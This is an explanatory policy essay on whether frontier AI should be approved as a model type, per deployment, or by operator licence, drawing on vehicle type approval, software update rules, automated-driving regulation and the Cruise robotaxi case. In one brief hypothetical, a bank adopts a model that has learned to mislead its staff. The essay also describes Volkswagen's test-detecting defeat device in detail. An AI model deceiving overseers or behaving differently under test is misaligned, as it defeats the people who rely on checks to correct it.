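# Should frontier AI be approved as a type, per deployment, or both?

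## What exactly is being approved?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they power chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Many countries approve new car designs, medicines and aircraft before the public can use them, and several proposals would do the same for frontier models. The United States has already begun something similar without formal rules. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the administration regularly stops frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. Any formal scheme must first define what inspectors examine, and with AI there is more than one option.

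In a hypothetical case, a hospital, a bank and a hobbyist all use the same model. At the hospital, it reads patient records and suggests drug doses. At the bank, it can move customers' money, up to a limit. The hobbyist has downloaded a copy and leaves it running overnight on a home computer, with access to a web browser and a command line, a text interface through which it can control the whole machine. A regulator with one team of inspectors must decide where to send them.

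The team could go to the developer and test one version of the model itself for what it can do and how it tends to behave. Vehicle regulators do the equivalent through type approval, in which they confirm before sale that a design meets the rules, and the approval then covers every copy made to that design. The AI counterpart is a model certificate, a finding on whether one version of a model is safe enough, whoever later uses it.

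Or the team could go to the bank and look at the payment limit, the staff who review odd transfers, and the filters on what customers can type. A deployment licence is permission to use a model in a stated setting, with stated users, tools and safeguards. The inspectors want to know whether this use is safe enough, and they learn little about the hospital by inspecting the bank.

A regulator could also approve the company rather than the model or the setting. An operator licence permits a company to run a service, based on its competence, resources and conduct. The regulator would check, for example, who reads the logs overnight, who can switch the service off, and whether the company reported its last incident.

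The three judgements can differ. A model may pass every test and still be used in a hospital where nobody checks the doses it suggests. A bank with good staff may adopt a model that has learned to mislead them. The hobbyist is not a company and has not applied for approval, so only an inspection of the model before its release would have come in time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, divide the policy debate along much the same lines, into model-based, use-based and entity-based regulation, and they favour the last. In their comparison, regulators approve individual drugs because little that a maker does after a drug has shipped can make it more dangerous, but supervise banks as a whole because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like the bank, and write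 that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". However, by "entity" they mean the large developer, which they illustrate with a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. An operator licence could apply to such a developer or to the hospital, and inspecting one would be very different from inspecting the other.

### Approval, registration, audit and liability

Writers on AI policy use "licensing" to mean much more than permission. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a system in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them. It also sketches separate licences for the data centre, for training and for deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "deployment license" for permission to release a new frontier model widely, by analogy with drug approval. Such a licence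 is closer to a model certificate than to a permit for one hospital. The paper adds in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity.

The word "approval" is more useful if it refers only to prior approval, where work may not start until a regulator has looked at the evidence and agreed.

| Instrument | What happens | Must the company wait for a government decision? |
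|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A regulator weighs evidence against a standard, then grants or refuses a certificate or licence | Yes |
| Self-certification | The company checks itself against a standard and declares that it complies | No |
| Registration | The company makes itself or its model known to a government agency | Only for its entry in the register |
| Transparency duty | The company publishes set facts or reports them to a regulator | No |
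| Audit | A regulator or an outside firm checks the company or product against a framework | Only if the law demands the audit first |
| Liability | A court makes the company pay for harm it has caused | No |

Self-certification and prior approval can use the same standard and even the same tests. They differ in who decides when the evidence is doubtful. A company that certifies itself makes that decision alone, and the regulator finds out later, if at all. Anderljung and colleagues expect self-regulation alone to fall short for frontier models, but they would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. Liability applies only after the harm, and it works poorly against a hobbyist with no money.

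Registration is easily confused with a licence. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models with no standard to meet and no test to pass. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data it was trained on, what tests they have run and what they know of its capabilities and risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and their software might check the register each time it called one. The government could halt a model's use across the country by suspending its registration. This power would be as strong as the power to revoke a licence, even though registration would involve no judgement of safety and so no approval.

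### What a model is made of

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which represent the strength of the connections between the units of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images, to change what it does.

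A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as single multiplications, used to train it. Developers count these steps in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers have used thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to distinguish frontier models from the rest; the higher figure is a hundred million billion billion steps. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that this measure is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins and others can verify it. The paper also identifies a weakness in the measure, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

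Anderljung and colleagues instead define frontier models as highly capable, broadly trained models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" because many of the checks they propose happen before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

A threshold of this sort determines who must apply, but not what the inspectors examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four possible bases for the threshold: the developer's size, the cost of the model, its performance on tests, or its impact, such as how many businesses use it. A law could use a developer's spending to decide who is covered and have inspectors test the model, or do the reverse.

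Scaffolding is software around the weights that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. It turns the hobbyist's download into an overnight agent. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model tends to refuse certain requests, and place others outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

How people get access to the model matters just as much. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to the model. The developer can monitor and filter the traffic and cut a customer off. With open weights, anyone can download the file, run it without the developer's external filters and fine-tune it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights can also leak without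 an open release. Anderljung and colleagues report that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction between models and systems with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. Lawyers need a more precise distinction, because a law may put one set of duties on the model's supplier and another on the system's supplier.

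In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for an agreed line between the two and found none. They screened 896 academic papers and collected more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and others. "AI system" was defined about twice as often as "AI model". Most of the official wording derives from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose own usage has changed. In 2019 its experts used "model" to mean a representation of the world outside the system. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum described a model in five ways, including as a representation, a component that draws inferences, and any function from inputs to outputs.

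Their own definition narrowly limits a model to its trained parameters, which here means the weights, and its architecture, the exact specification of how inputs pass through them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that ties the parts together. A piece belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. This excludes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer writes for the model), a database in which the model looks up facts, and the setting that controls how random its answers are. It includes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning produce and attach to an unchanged base model.

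These tests are clear, but they give an uncomfortable result in the invented case. If the hospital trains a small adapter on its own radiology reports, it has changed the model, so a regulator that certified models and watched only for changes to them would review the hospital again. That regulator would not review the bank for rewriting its system prompt and raising the payment limit tenfold, though the bank's change may well be riskier.

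In September 2025, a Chinese court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court held them responsible after examining how they had set up the app, including their changes to the system prompts and their safety settings. Both developers have appealed. As Sun and colleagues read the case, the developers had changed the system's behaviour without changing the model.

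Filters are harder to classify as part of the model or the system. Many contain trained parameters, and Sun and colleagues count such a filter as part of a model "in some cases", yet elsewhere they class output filters as parts of the system. Companies also use the two terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card", a document on a model's properties and tests, for GPT-3, but switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product. A test result in such a document may therefore describe the weights alone or the weights combined with a filter, while a hobbyist who downloads a model has only the weights. Sun and colleagues support the proposal that each supplier should state in its documentation exactly what it counts as part of its model.

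They leave some questions open, such as whether an agent's tools are part of the system. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts that "the model" can remain the basic unit of regulation if researchers succeed with continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use. A certificate for one version would then no longer describe the model in use a week later.

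### Exact copies, different uses

For now, most weights stay fixed between releases, so AI models can be copied more reliably than cars. A sound car design can still yield a bad car if a machine tool is worn or a batch of steel is poor. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design through type certification and the manufacture of duplicates through production certification. Software hardly needs the second step. In its 2002 guidance for medical device makers, *General Principles of Software Validation*, the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that it is not hard to make thousands of copies that work exactly like the original, and that nearly all software faults originate in design and development. An inspector can confirm that two sets of weights are identical by comparing the files. But a flaw in the original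 is present in every copy from the first day.

The other difference makes the regulator's job harder. A car leaves the factory with its engine, brakes and controls in place, and most owners change little. A model arrives unfinished, and each user supplies the instructions, the tools, the filters and the amount of computing it may spend on a problem. The amount of computing alone can change what the model is able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when given longer to think. So the bank and the hobbyist can run identical weights, but the bank's model operates under a payment limit and a fraud team, while the hobbyist's has access to a command line and no one supervising it.

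## How does type approval of vehicles work?

A car maker that wants to sell a new design in the European Union needs approval from only one member state. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets the rules for cars, vans, buses, lorries and their trailers. Once one country's approval authority has certified a design, the other countries may not block the sale or registration of vehicles built to it, with few exceptions.

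### From application to certificate

The maker chooses an approval authority and sends it an information folder containing a standard form that describes the vehicle, along with drawings, data and photographs. The maker must also declare that no other authority has refused the same design or withdrawn its approval. If one authority refuses the design, the maker cannot apply in another country. Authorities must also reject an old design resubmitted under a new name with only small changes. Without these rules, the maker would have good reason to look for a lenient authority, because it chooses the authority and pays its fees.

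Next, a technical service, a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, tests representative vehicles supplied by the maker. Computer simulation can replace a physical test if the rules allow it and the authority agrees. Meanwhile, the authority checks that the factory has procedures to make sure later cars match the design.

A maker can submit the whole car in one operation, or collect separate approvals for systems and components, such as the steering, tyres or lamps, and then present the full set. Some parts work only in combination with others, so a laboratory cannot judge them alone. The authority must then restrict the part's approval and state on the certificate the conditions for fitting it. When it later approves a vehicle containing that part, it must check that the maker met those conditions. A language model is much like such a part, because how it behaves also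 depends on what it is combined with.

If the design passes, the authority issues a numbered certificate and attaches the folder and the test results, which become the baseline for judging later changes. But it must refuse a design that presents a serious risk to safety, even if the design meets every technical rule, and it must explain the refusal to the other countries.

### Checks on the cars themselves

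The authority's certificate covers the design. For each car it builds, the maker issues a certificate of conformity, a signed statement that the car matches the approved type. The signer must be an employee who can legally bind the company. Since July 2026, an electronic record can replace the paper certificate.

Conformity of production checks establish whether the cars a factory makes still match the approved design. The approval authority takes samples at the maker's premises and tests them as often as the rules for each system require, or at least once every three years where those rules set no interval. If the cars no longer match the design, the authority must either get the maker to correct production or withdraw the approval.

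Market surveillance authorities check vehicles that are already on sale or on the road. They must work independently of the approval authority, even where both belong to the same organisation. Each country must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles it registered the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with two million registrations would therefore test at least 50 vehicles, ten of them for emissions. Such a small sample can still reveal a lot if the vehicles are alike.

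When a vehicle does not comply with the rules, the maker must immediately correct the fault, take the vehicle off the market or recall it, and must tell the authority that approved it. Withdrawing the approval is a separate step that removes the legal basis for selling more vehicles of that type. An approval also becomes invalid if the maker obtained it with falsified results or by withholding data that would have led to a refusal.

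### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards but does not approve designs before sale. It buys cars and tests them, investigates defects and can order a recall.

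Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, and self-certification would hardly work otherwise. A manufacturer can certify its own braking test if the standard fixes the speed, surface and stopping distance, because NHTSA can repeat the test and should get the same result. If the standard required only "acceptable" braking, the manufacturer would decide what counted as acceptable.

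With self-certification, manufacturers don't have to wait for approval and the government doesn't need a large staff of examiners. However, the public bears more of the risk of an honest mistake by the manufacturer, since thousands of cars may be on the road before anyone outside the company has tested one. The European system also depends on checks after sale, but it gives regulators a chance to stop a bad design before then.

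### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Approval before sale failed badly with Volkswagen's diesel cars, in both Europe and the United States. Emissions are an exception to American self-certification, because a maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car. Volkswagen had EPA certificates and European type approvals for cars whose software was designed to defeat the emissions test.

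In the official test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls at full strength during the test and turned them down on the road. Engineers call such a feature a defeat device. Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy in emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting the device to about 482,000 cars in the United States, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

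The laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly, so repeating the same kind of test would have produced more good results. Production checks would not have exposed the problem either, because every car matched the approved design, including its hidden software. Only a test under conditions that the software did not recognise could expose it.

In 2013, two years before the scandal, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, assessed the approval law then in force and found it suitable for its main goals, according to the preamble to the EU's 2018 regulation. A later paragraph, reproduced on the website EU Monitor, refers to "recent problems" that had shown the need for a fundamental revision.

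EU emissions law had prohibited defeat devices since 2007, so a new ban alone would have changed little. The European Union did widen the ban in 2018 to any design feature that alters a vehicle's performance during a test so that it breaks the rules in normal use. But the more useful changes made cheating harder to hide:

- Approval authorities and technical services can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.
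- Where a test procedure allows a range of conditions, inspectors checking production must choose values within it at random.
- The Commission tests vehicles itself, and may not use the technical service that ran the original approval test.
- The Commission also reviews the approval authorities, normally once every five years, including a random sample of the approvals they have granted.

The Commission can also fine a maker up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The road test probably matters most, because traffic, hills and weather differ from one drive to the next, making the test harder for a car's software to detect. Access to the code helps only if an inspector knows what to look for among millions of lines.

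### When a changed design needs a new approval

Makers alter their cars throughout a production run, and requiring a full approval for every small change would be impractical. The law therefore defines a type as a group of vehicles that share a set of listed features. For a passenger car, these are essentially the maker and the main structure of the body. A type can contain several variants, which may differ in the kind of engine, and each variant can contain several versions. If one version loses its approval, the others keep theirs.

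The maker must report any change to the details in the information package without delay. The authority, not the maker, then decides how to treat it:

| The authority's decision | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The details have changed, but the vehicle still complies and nobody needs to repeat a test | The authority reissues the changed pages |
| Extension of approval | The change calls for further tests, alters the certificate itself, or follows from a new legal requirement | The authority issues an updated certificate with the next extension number |
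| New approval | An extension cannot cover the change | The maker applies again |

For example, a corrected drawing of a bracket might need only a revision. Larger brake discs might need a new braking test, and therefore an extension, but the steering, lighting and crash results would remain valid. An extension saves work because the authority repeats only the tests that the change has put in doubt. This depends on knowing which tests those are, and with a car, engineers can usually trace the effects of a new brake disc from one part to the next.

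An approval can also become invalid even if nobody has changed the car, if a new safety rule becomes compulsory and the authority cannot extend the approval to cover it. For cars and vans, the authority must check the type against all current rules seven years after the last update to its information package, but need not repeat the tests.

Some vehicles are built in stages by several companies. For example, a firm may buy an approved van and convert it into a camper. The van's approval does not cover the conversion, so the firm must obtain approval for its own stage and is responsible for whatever it adds or modifies. The van's maker must pass on information about changes that could affect later stages. An importer or dealer takes on the maker's legal duties if it modifies a vehicle in a way that could stop it complying.

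### Software updates

Carmakers can now send new software to thousands of cars overnight, and an update may affect the brakes or steering. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers such updates. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments negotiate common vehicle rules. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the European Union later added it to the requirements for approving a whole vehicle.

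Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. Inspectors audit these procedures, and a maker cannot get type approval without them. *UNECE R156*, by the software company itemis, says the rules apply to updates that a mechanic installs by cable as well as those sent over the air.

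Software relevant to an approval has an identification number, the RXSWIN. The testing company UL's *Software update management systems* gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The number begins with "RX79", and the maker adds a code for the version of the steering software. The maker must be able to show at any time which software versions each number covers. If an update fails halfway, the maker must be able to restore the earlier state.

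For every update, the maker assesses whether the change affects the approval. A new map display would not normally affect the steering approval, but new steering software might need an extension, which the maker has to request from the authority. The authority therefore sees only the updates that the maker has judged relevant. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it makes the quality of the maker's procedures part of the approval. The identification number helps an inspector find out which software is running in a car, but not whether that software is safe.

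Updates also raise a legal problem, because type approval covers new vehicles while national registration law governs cars that people already own. Zastrow (2021), presenting for the carmaker Stellantis, listed this as an open point. A carmaker could apply to extend its approval or for a new one, but countries still had to harmonise their laws so that owners' cars could lawfully receive the approved update.

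Governments are still working out the rules for vehicle software. A May 2026 proposal, listed on the document website GlobalAutoRegs, would add rules on software identification and updates to 13 UN regulations, including those on brakes, steering and driver assistance. A revised version of Regulation 156 may also require manufacturers to change their management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

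### Automated driving and the safety case

Type approval suits ordinary cars well. A car's design stays much the same between planned changes, regulators have learned from a century of accidents which hazards to test for, and a car that stops quickly on a test track will usually stop quickly on a similar road. Software updates have made designs less stable, though, and Volkswagen deliberately built cars that performed better in emissions tests than on the road. Automated driving is also harder to test because nobody can list every situation the car will meet. A braking test has a few variables, whereas at a busy junction the car may have to respond to a cyclist, a dog and a police officer waving traffic through.

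On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, and a matching Global Technical Regulation for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and reporting once vehicles are on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

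The safety management system is the maker's organisation for finding and controlling risks, from development through to use on the road. Under the draft global text, it includes regular internal and external audits, according to Sidley. The safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. The maker must state the conditions in which the driving system is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light, and show that it has dealt with the hazards there. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

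The maker still provides test evidence, which combines simulation, trials on a test track and driving on real roads. The authority judges whether this evidence is credible and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. But many of the requirements cannot be settled by a single test. For example, no finite number of test drives could prove that an automated driving system (ADS) meets the provision in the global text that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

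After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities, and the vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-related data. Serious crashes are rare, so regulators would like to detect problems sooner. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Both signals are useful, although they concern crashes that resemble those already in the records.

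Under the flexible approach, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. This affects other countries too, because those in the UN agreement behind Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals. A September 2026 paper from the United Kingdom found that some requirements in the regulation have no instructions for assessing them, and that some instructions relate to no requirement. Governments expect to adopt a guidance document in March 2027 that is meant to make decisions more consistent.

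The European Union has been cautious in approving driverless vehicles. Since 2022, its rules have supplemented tests of driverless systems with the maker's safety documentation because, the EU explains, these systems are so complex. Under a scheme for small series, makers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of a type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that cap with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. For this task, the rules return to concrete test scenarios, such as an object behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the authority sets pass and fail criteria. Regulators can list most of what can go wrong in a car park because the area is small and the cars move slowly.

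Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object, it should take effect around the end of January 2027. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving had expected a wait of only about a month. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the global text into its own law. NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

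The rules for changing an approved driving system are still unsettled. UN vehicle regulations, such as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) on driver assistance, commonly contain a clause on modification and extension. These clauses leave open how large a software change must be before an authority has to review the system again. The negotiators have listed "system updates and thresholds" for a second phase of work, which is due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and to produce draft amendments by January 2029.

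The same list covers whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the car. The United Kingdom has pointed out that this would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle that uses the system. It also warns that the requirements are hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that one company might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

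In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. Japan has warned that after an accident, investigators may be unable to see why such a model made a decision or to reproduce it. Extending an approval normally relies on engineers being able to say which tests a change affects, and they may not be able to do this well for a retrained end-to-end model. The Netherlands has presented an alternative in which authorities would regulate how the company handles data, development, testing and model changes, and would not have to re-approve each update.

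## What do area and operator permits add for vehicles?

In Britain, a company needs an operator's licence to carry paying passengers by bus, even if the bus has passed every test of its design. The licence comes from a traffic commissioner, an official who regulates bus and lorry firms. The commissioner examines the firm's record, finances and maintenance arrangements, and whether it employs a qualified transport manager. In most of the country, the firm must then register each local route and timetable before the service starts. In London and other places with franchising, a public body decides which routes run and who runs them.

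A type approval cannot replace these permissions, because it covers the bus as it left the factory. The authority that tested the new bus does not know whether the firm that buys it will replace worn brake pads, or whether the bus will run along a dual carriageway or past a school. A driver deals with many of the other problems that come up, such as a passenger who collapses or a fire engine that needs to get past. When there is no driver, the laws on driverless services make particular companies responsible for that work.

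### Four approvals for a British robotaxi

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets the rules for self-driving vehicles in England, Scotland and Wales. Once the whole Act is in force, a taxi service with nobody in the driving seat will need four approvals:

| Approval | Who holds it | What the regulator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | The vehicle's maker | Does the design meet the technical rules? |
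| Authorisation as self-driving | The company responsible for how the vehicle drives | Can it drive itself safely and legally, and where? |
| Operator licence | The company that oversees the journeys | Is the company fit to deal with problems on the road? |
| Passenger permit | The company that provides the service | Should this service run in this area, and on what terms? |

The Vehicle Certification Agency handles type approval and authorisation as separate decisions. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A car may pass in some places but not others, so authorisation covers both the design and the area, and must state the locations and circumstances in which the car passes. Engineers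 call these conditions the operational design domain, which might be a town, a list of streets, or any road without snow.

Each authorised vehicle must also have a company responsible for how it drives, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. This is usually the developer or the manufacturer. The company must keep the vehicle up to standard throughout its life, so the regulator will want to know whether it can afford to keep updating the software.

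The operator licence applies to journeys with no "user-in-charge", meaning a person in the car who can take over the driving. The operator must detect and respond to problems, for example by sending a support vehicle or helping passengers remotely. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport suggests checking whether an applicant has criminal convictions, and whether it has misled regulators anywhere in the world. One company may hold both the authorisation and the operator licence.

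### The passenger permit

Part 5 of the Act, *Permits for automated passenger services* (2024), covers vehicles that can travel autonomously and vehicles in trials to develop that ability, so a service with a safety driver can also hold a permit. The permit replaces ordinary taxi or bus licensing for the area and vehicles it names. According to the official guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the Vehicle Certification Agency, not the permit scheme, assesses whether a vehicle can drive itself. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) issues the permits and assesses the service. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) lists what the DVSA would examine, including maintenance, insurance, plans for road closures and the protection of passengers.

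In England, a taxi-like service also needs consent from the taxi licensing authority in every area where it will run. There were 263 such authorities in April 2024. Transport for London (TfL) is the authority for Greater London. A bus-like service needs local consent only where a public body franchises the buses.

A local authority has six weeks to consent to a permit or refuse. If it does not reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. Wong writes in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, that authorities may impose conditions, but the official guidance allows only a yes or a no. An authority that wants changes must therefore negotiate them before the formal request arrives. If it refuses with written reasons, DVSA cannot grant the permit, and the Act gives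 the applicant no specific right of appeal. DVSA must also consult the police, other emergency services and highway authorities if the service is likely to affect them substantially, but they cannot veto the permit.

Local authorities can consider where the cars will park, how they will affect congestion, whether disabled people can use them and how the service fits local transport policy. They have no duty to assess the driving. Transport for London wants self-driving services to support safer and more reliable roads, better access, cleaner air and protection against crime. A service with a faultless driving system might still fail on several of these points. For example, a hundred empty cars circling a railway station between fares would delay buses even if they never hit anyone.

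A permit can last five years at most, the same as an operator's licence for private hire cars, which passengers must book in advance. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had recommended a maximum of three. Permits in the current pilot phase will last only about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw a permit before it expires if, for example, the company breaks a condition, or its cars repeatedly break traffic law or unacceptably delay an ambulance. It can also do so if the application contained a false statement, even one the applicant believed. In urgent cases, DVSA may suspend a permit first and hear the company's side afterwards.

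Britain has only part of this system so far. On 15 May 2026, Part 5 came into force except for its civil sanctions and some procedural provisions, as Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records. The government plans to bring in authorisation and operator licensing in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, the pilot scheme relies on older law:

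- The vehicle needs type approval or a special order, which exempts it from rules it cannot meet, such as those that assume a driver.
- The government must list it, under an Act of 2018, as capable of safely driving itself.
- The company needs a passenger permit if it carries passengers.

Because there is no separate operator licence yet, the permit holder and its partners take on extra duties, including software updates, maintenance and dealing with breakdowns. Without civil sanctions, DVSA has few enforcement options between issuing a warning and changing the permit.

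### California and Germany

In California, two state agencies issue permits for self-driving cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles under the federal system, so no agency has approved the design before the state becomes involved. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. A deployment permit limits the cars to stated areas, speeds and conditions.

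To run a taxi service, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger carriers. The CPUC distinguishes between carrying passengers in a pilot and charging them, and it requires a passenger safety plan for driverless services. A company can therefore lawfully drive empty robotaxis around San Francisco before it has permission to sell rides.

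Cities in California cannot veto driverless car permits. In August 2023, San Francisco's transport and fire officials objected to letting Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. The fire department had recorded dozens of cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. The CPUC, the state regulator, still approved the expansion by three votes to one.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the area where it operates. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper then applies to an authority in the relevant state to approve a defined operating area, and that authority considers whether the vehicle suits the roads there. The keeper must also provide technical supervision by a person who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres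 the vehicle proposes. A company that carries paying passengers needs a further licence under passenger transport law.

A German company that wants to run the same vehicle in another city can keep its federal permit and apply to the state authority for a new operating area. In Britain, the national agency will decide where the car can drive safely, and the local authority will decide whether it wants the service. The German arrangement brings more local knowledge into the safety decision, since a state official is more likely to know about an awkward junction or a street that floods. But it requires state authorities to understand what a driving system can and cannot handle, and few have had much practice.

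### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over before it stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

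Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably stopped some officials from seeing it clearly. It also said the staff had chosen to rely on the video and had not pointed out the dragging.

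On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, and the CPUC suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

The DMV suspended Cruise because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The safety finding concerned the design, since every car with that software might have pulled over in the same way. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision. If the software had been the only problem, the DMV could have tested the repair and lifted the suspension.

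The finding of misrepresentation was about Cruise's conduct as an operator, so no software update could fix the problem. The DMV gets most of its crash evidence from companies, including videos, logs and explanations. After the 3 October meeting, it had good reason to doubt that Cruise's next report would be complete. A regulator with power only over designs would have had to treat Cruise's software no differently from identical software made by a more candid company.

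Federal prosecutors later reached a similar conclusion. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false crash report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following month. By then, Cruise had not resumed driverless service in California.

### One robotaxi, three changes

Suppose that a robotaxi service starts in Leeds in 2028, when the full British Act should be in force. A carmaker holds the type approval. A software developer is responsible for the driving, and a fleet company holds both the operator licence and the passenger permit. The service then changes in one of three ways:

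| Approval | New driving software | Extra service in York | New fleet company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | Extension if the update affects the approval | No change | No change |
| Authorisation | Possibly reopened | Must change if it covers only Leeds | No change if the developer remains responsible |
| Operator licence | Normally no change | Normally no change | The new company needs one |
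| Passenger permit | Normally no change | Must change, with local consent | The new company needs one, with local consent |

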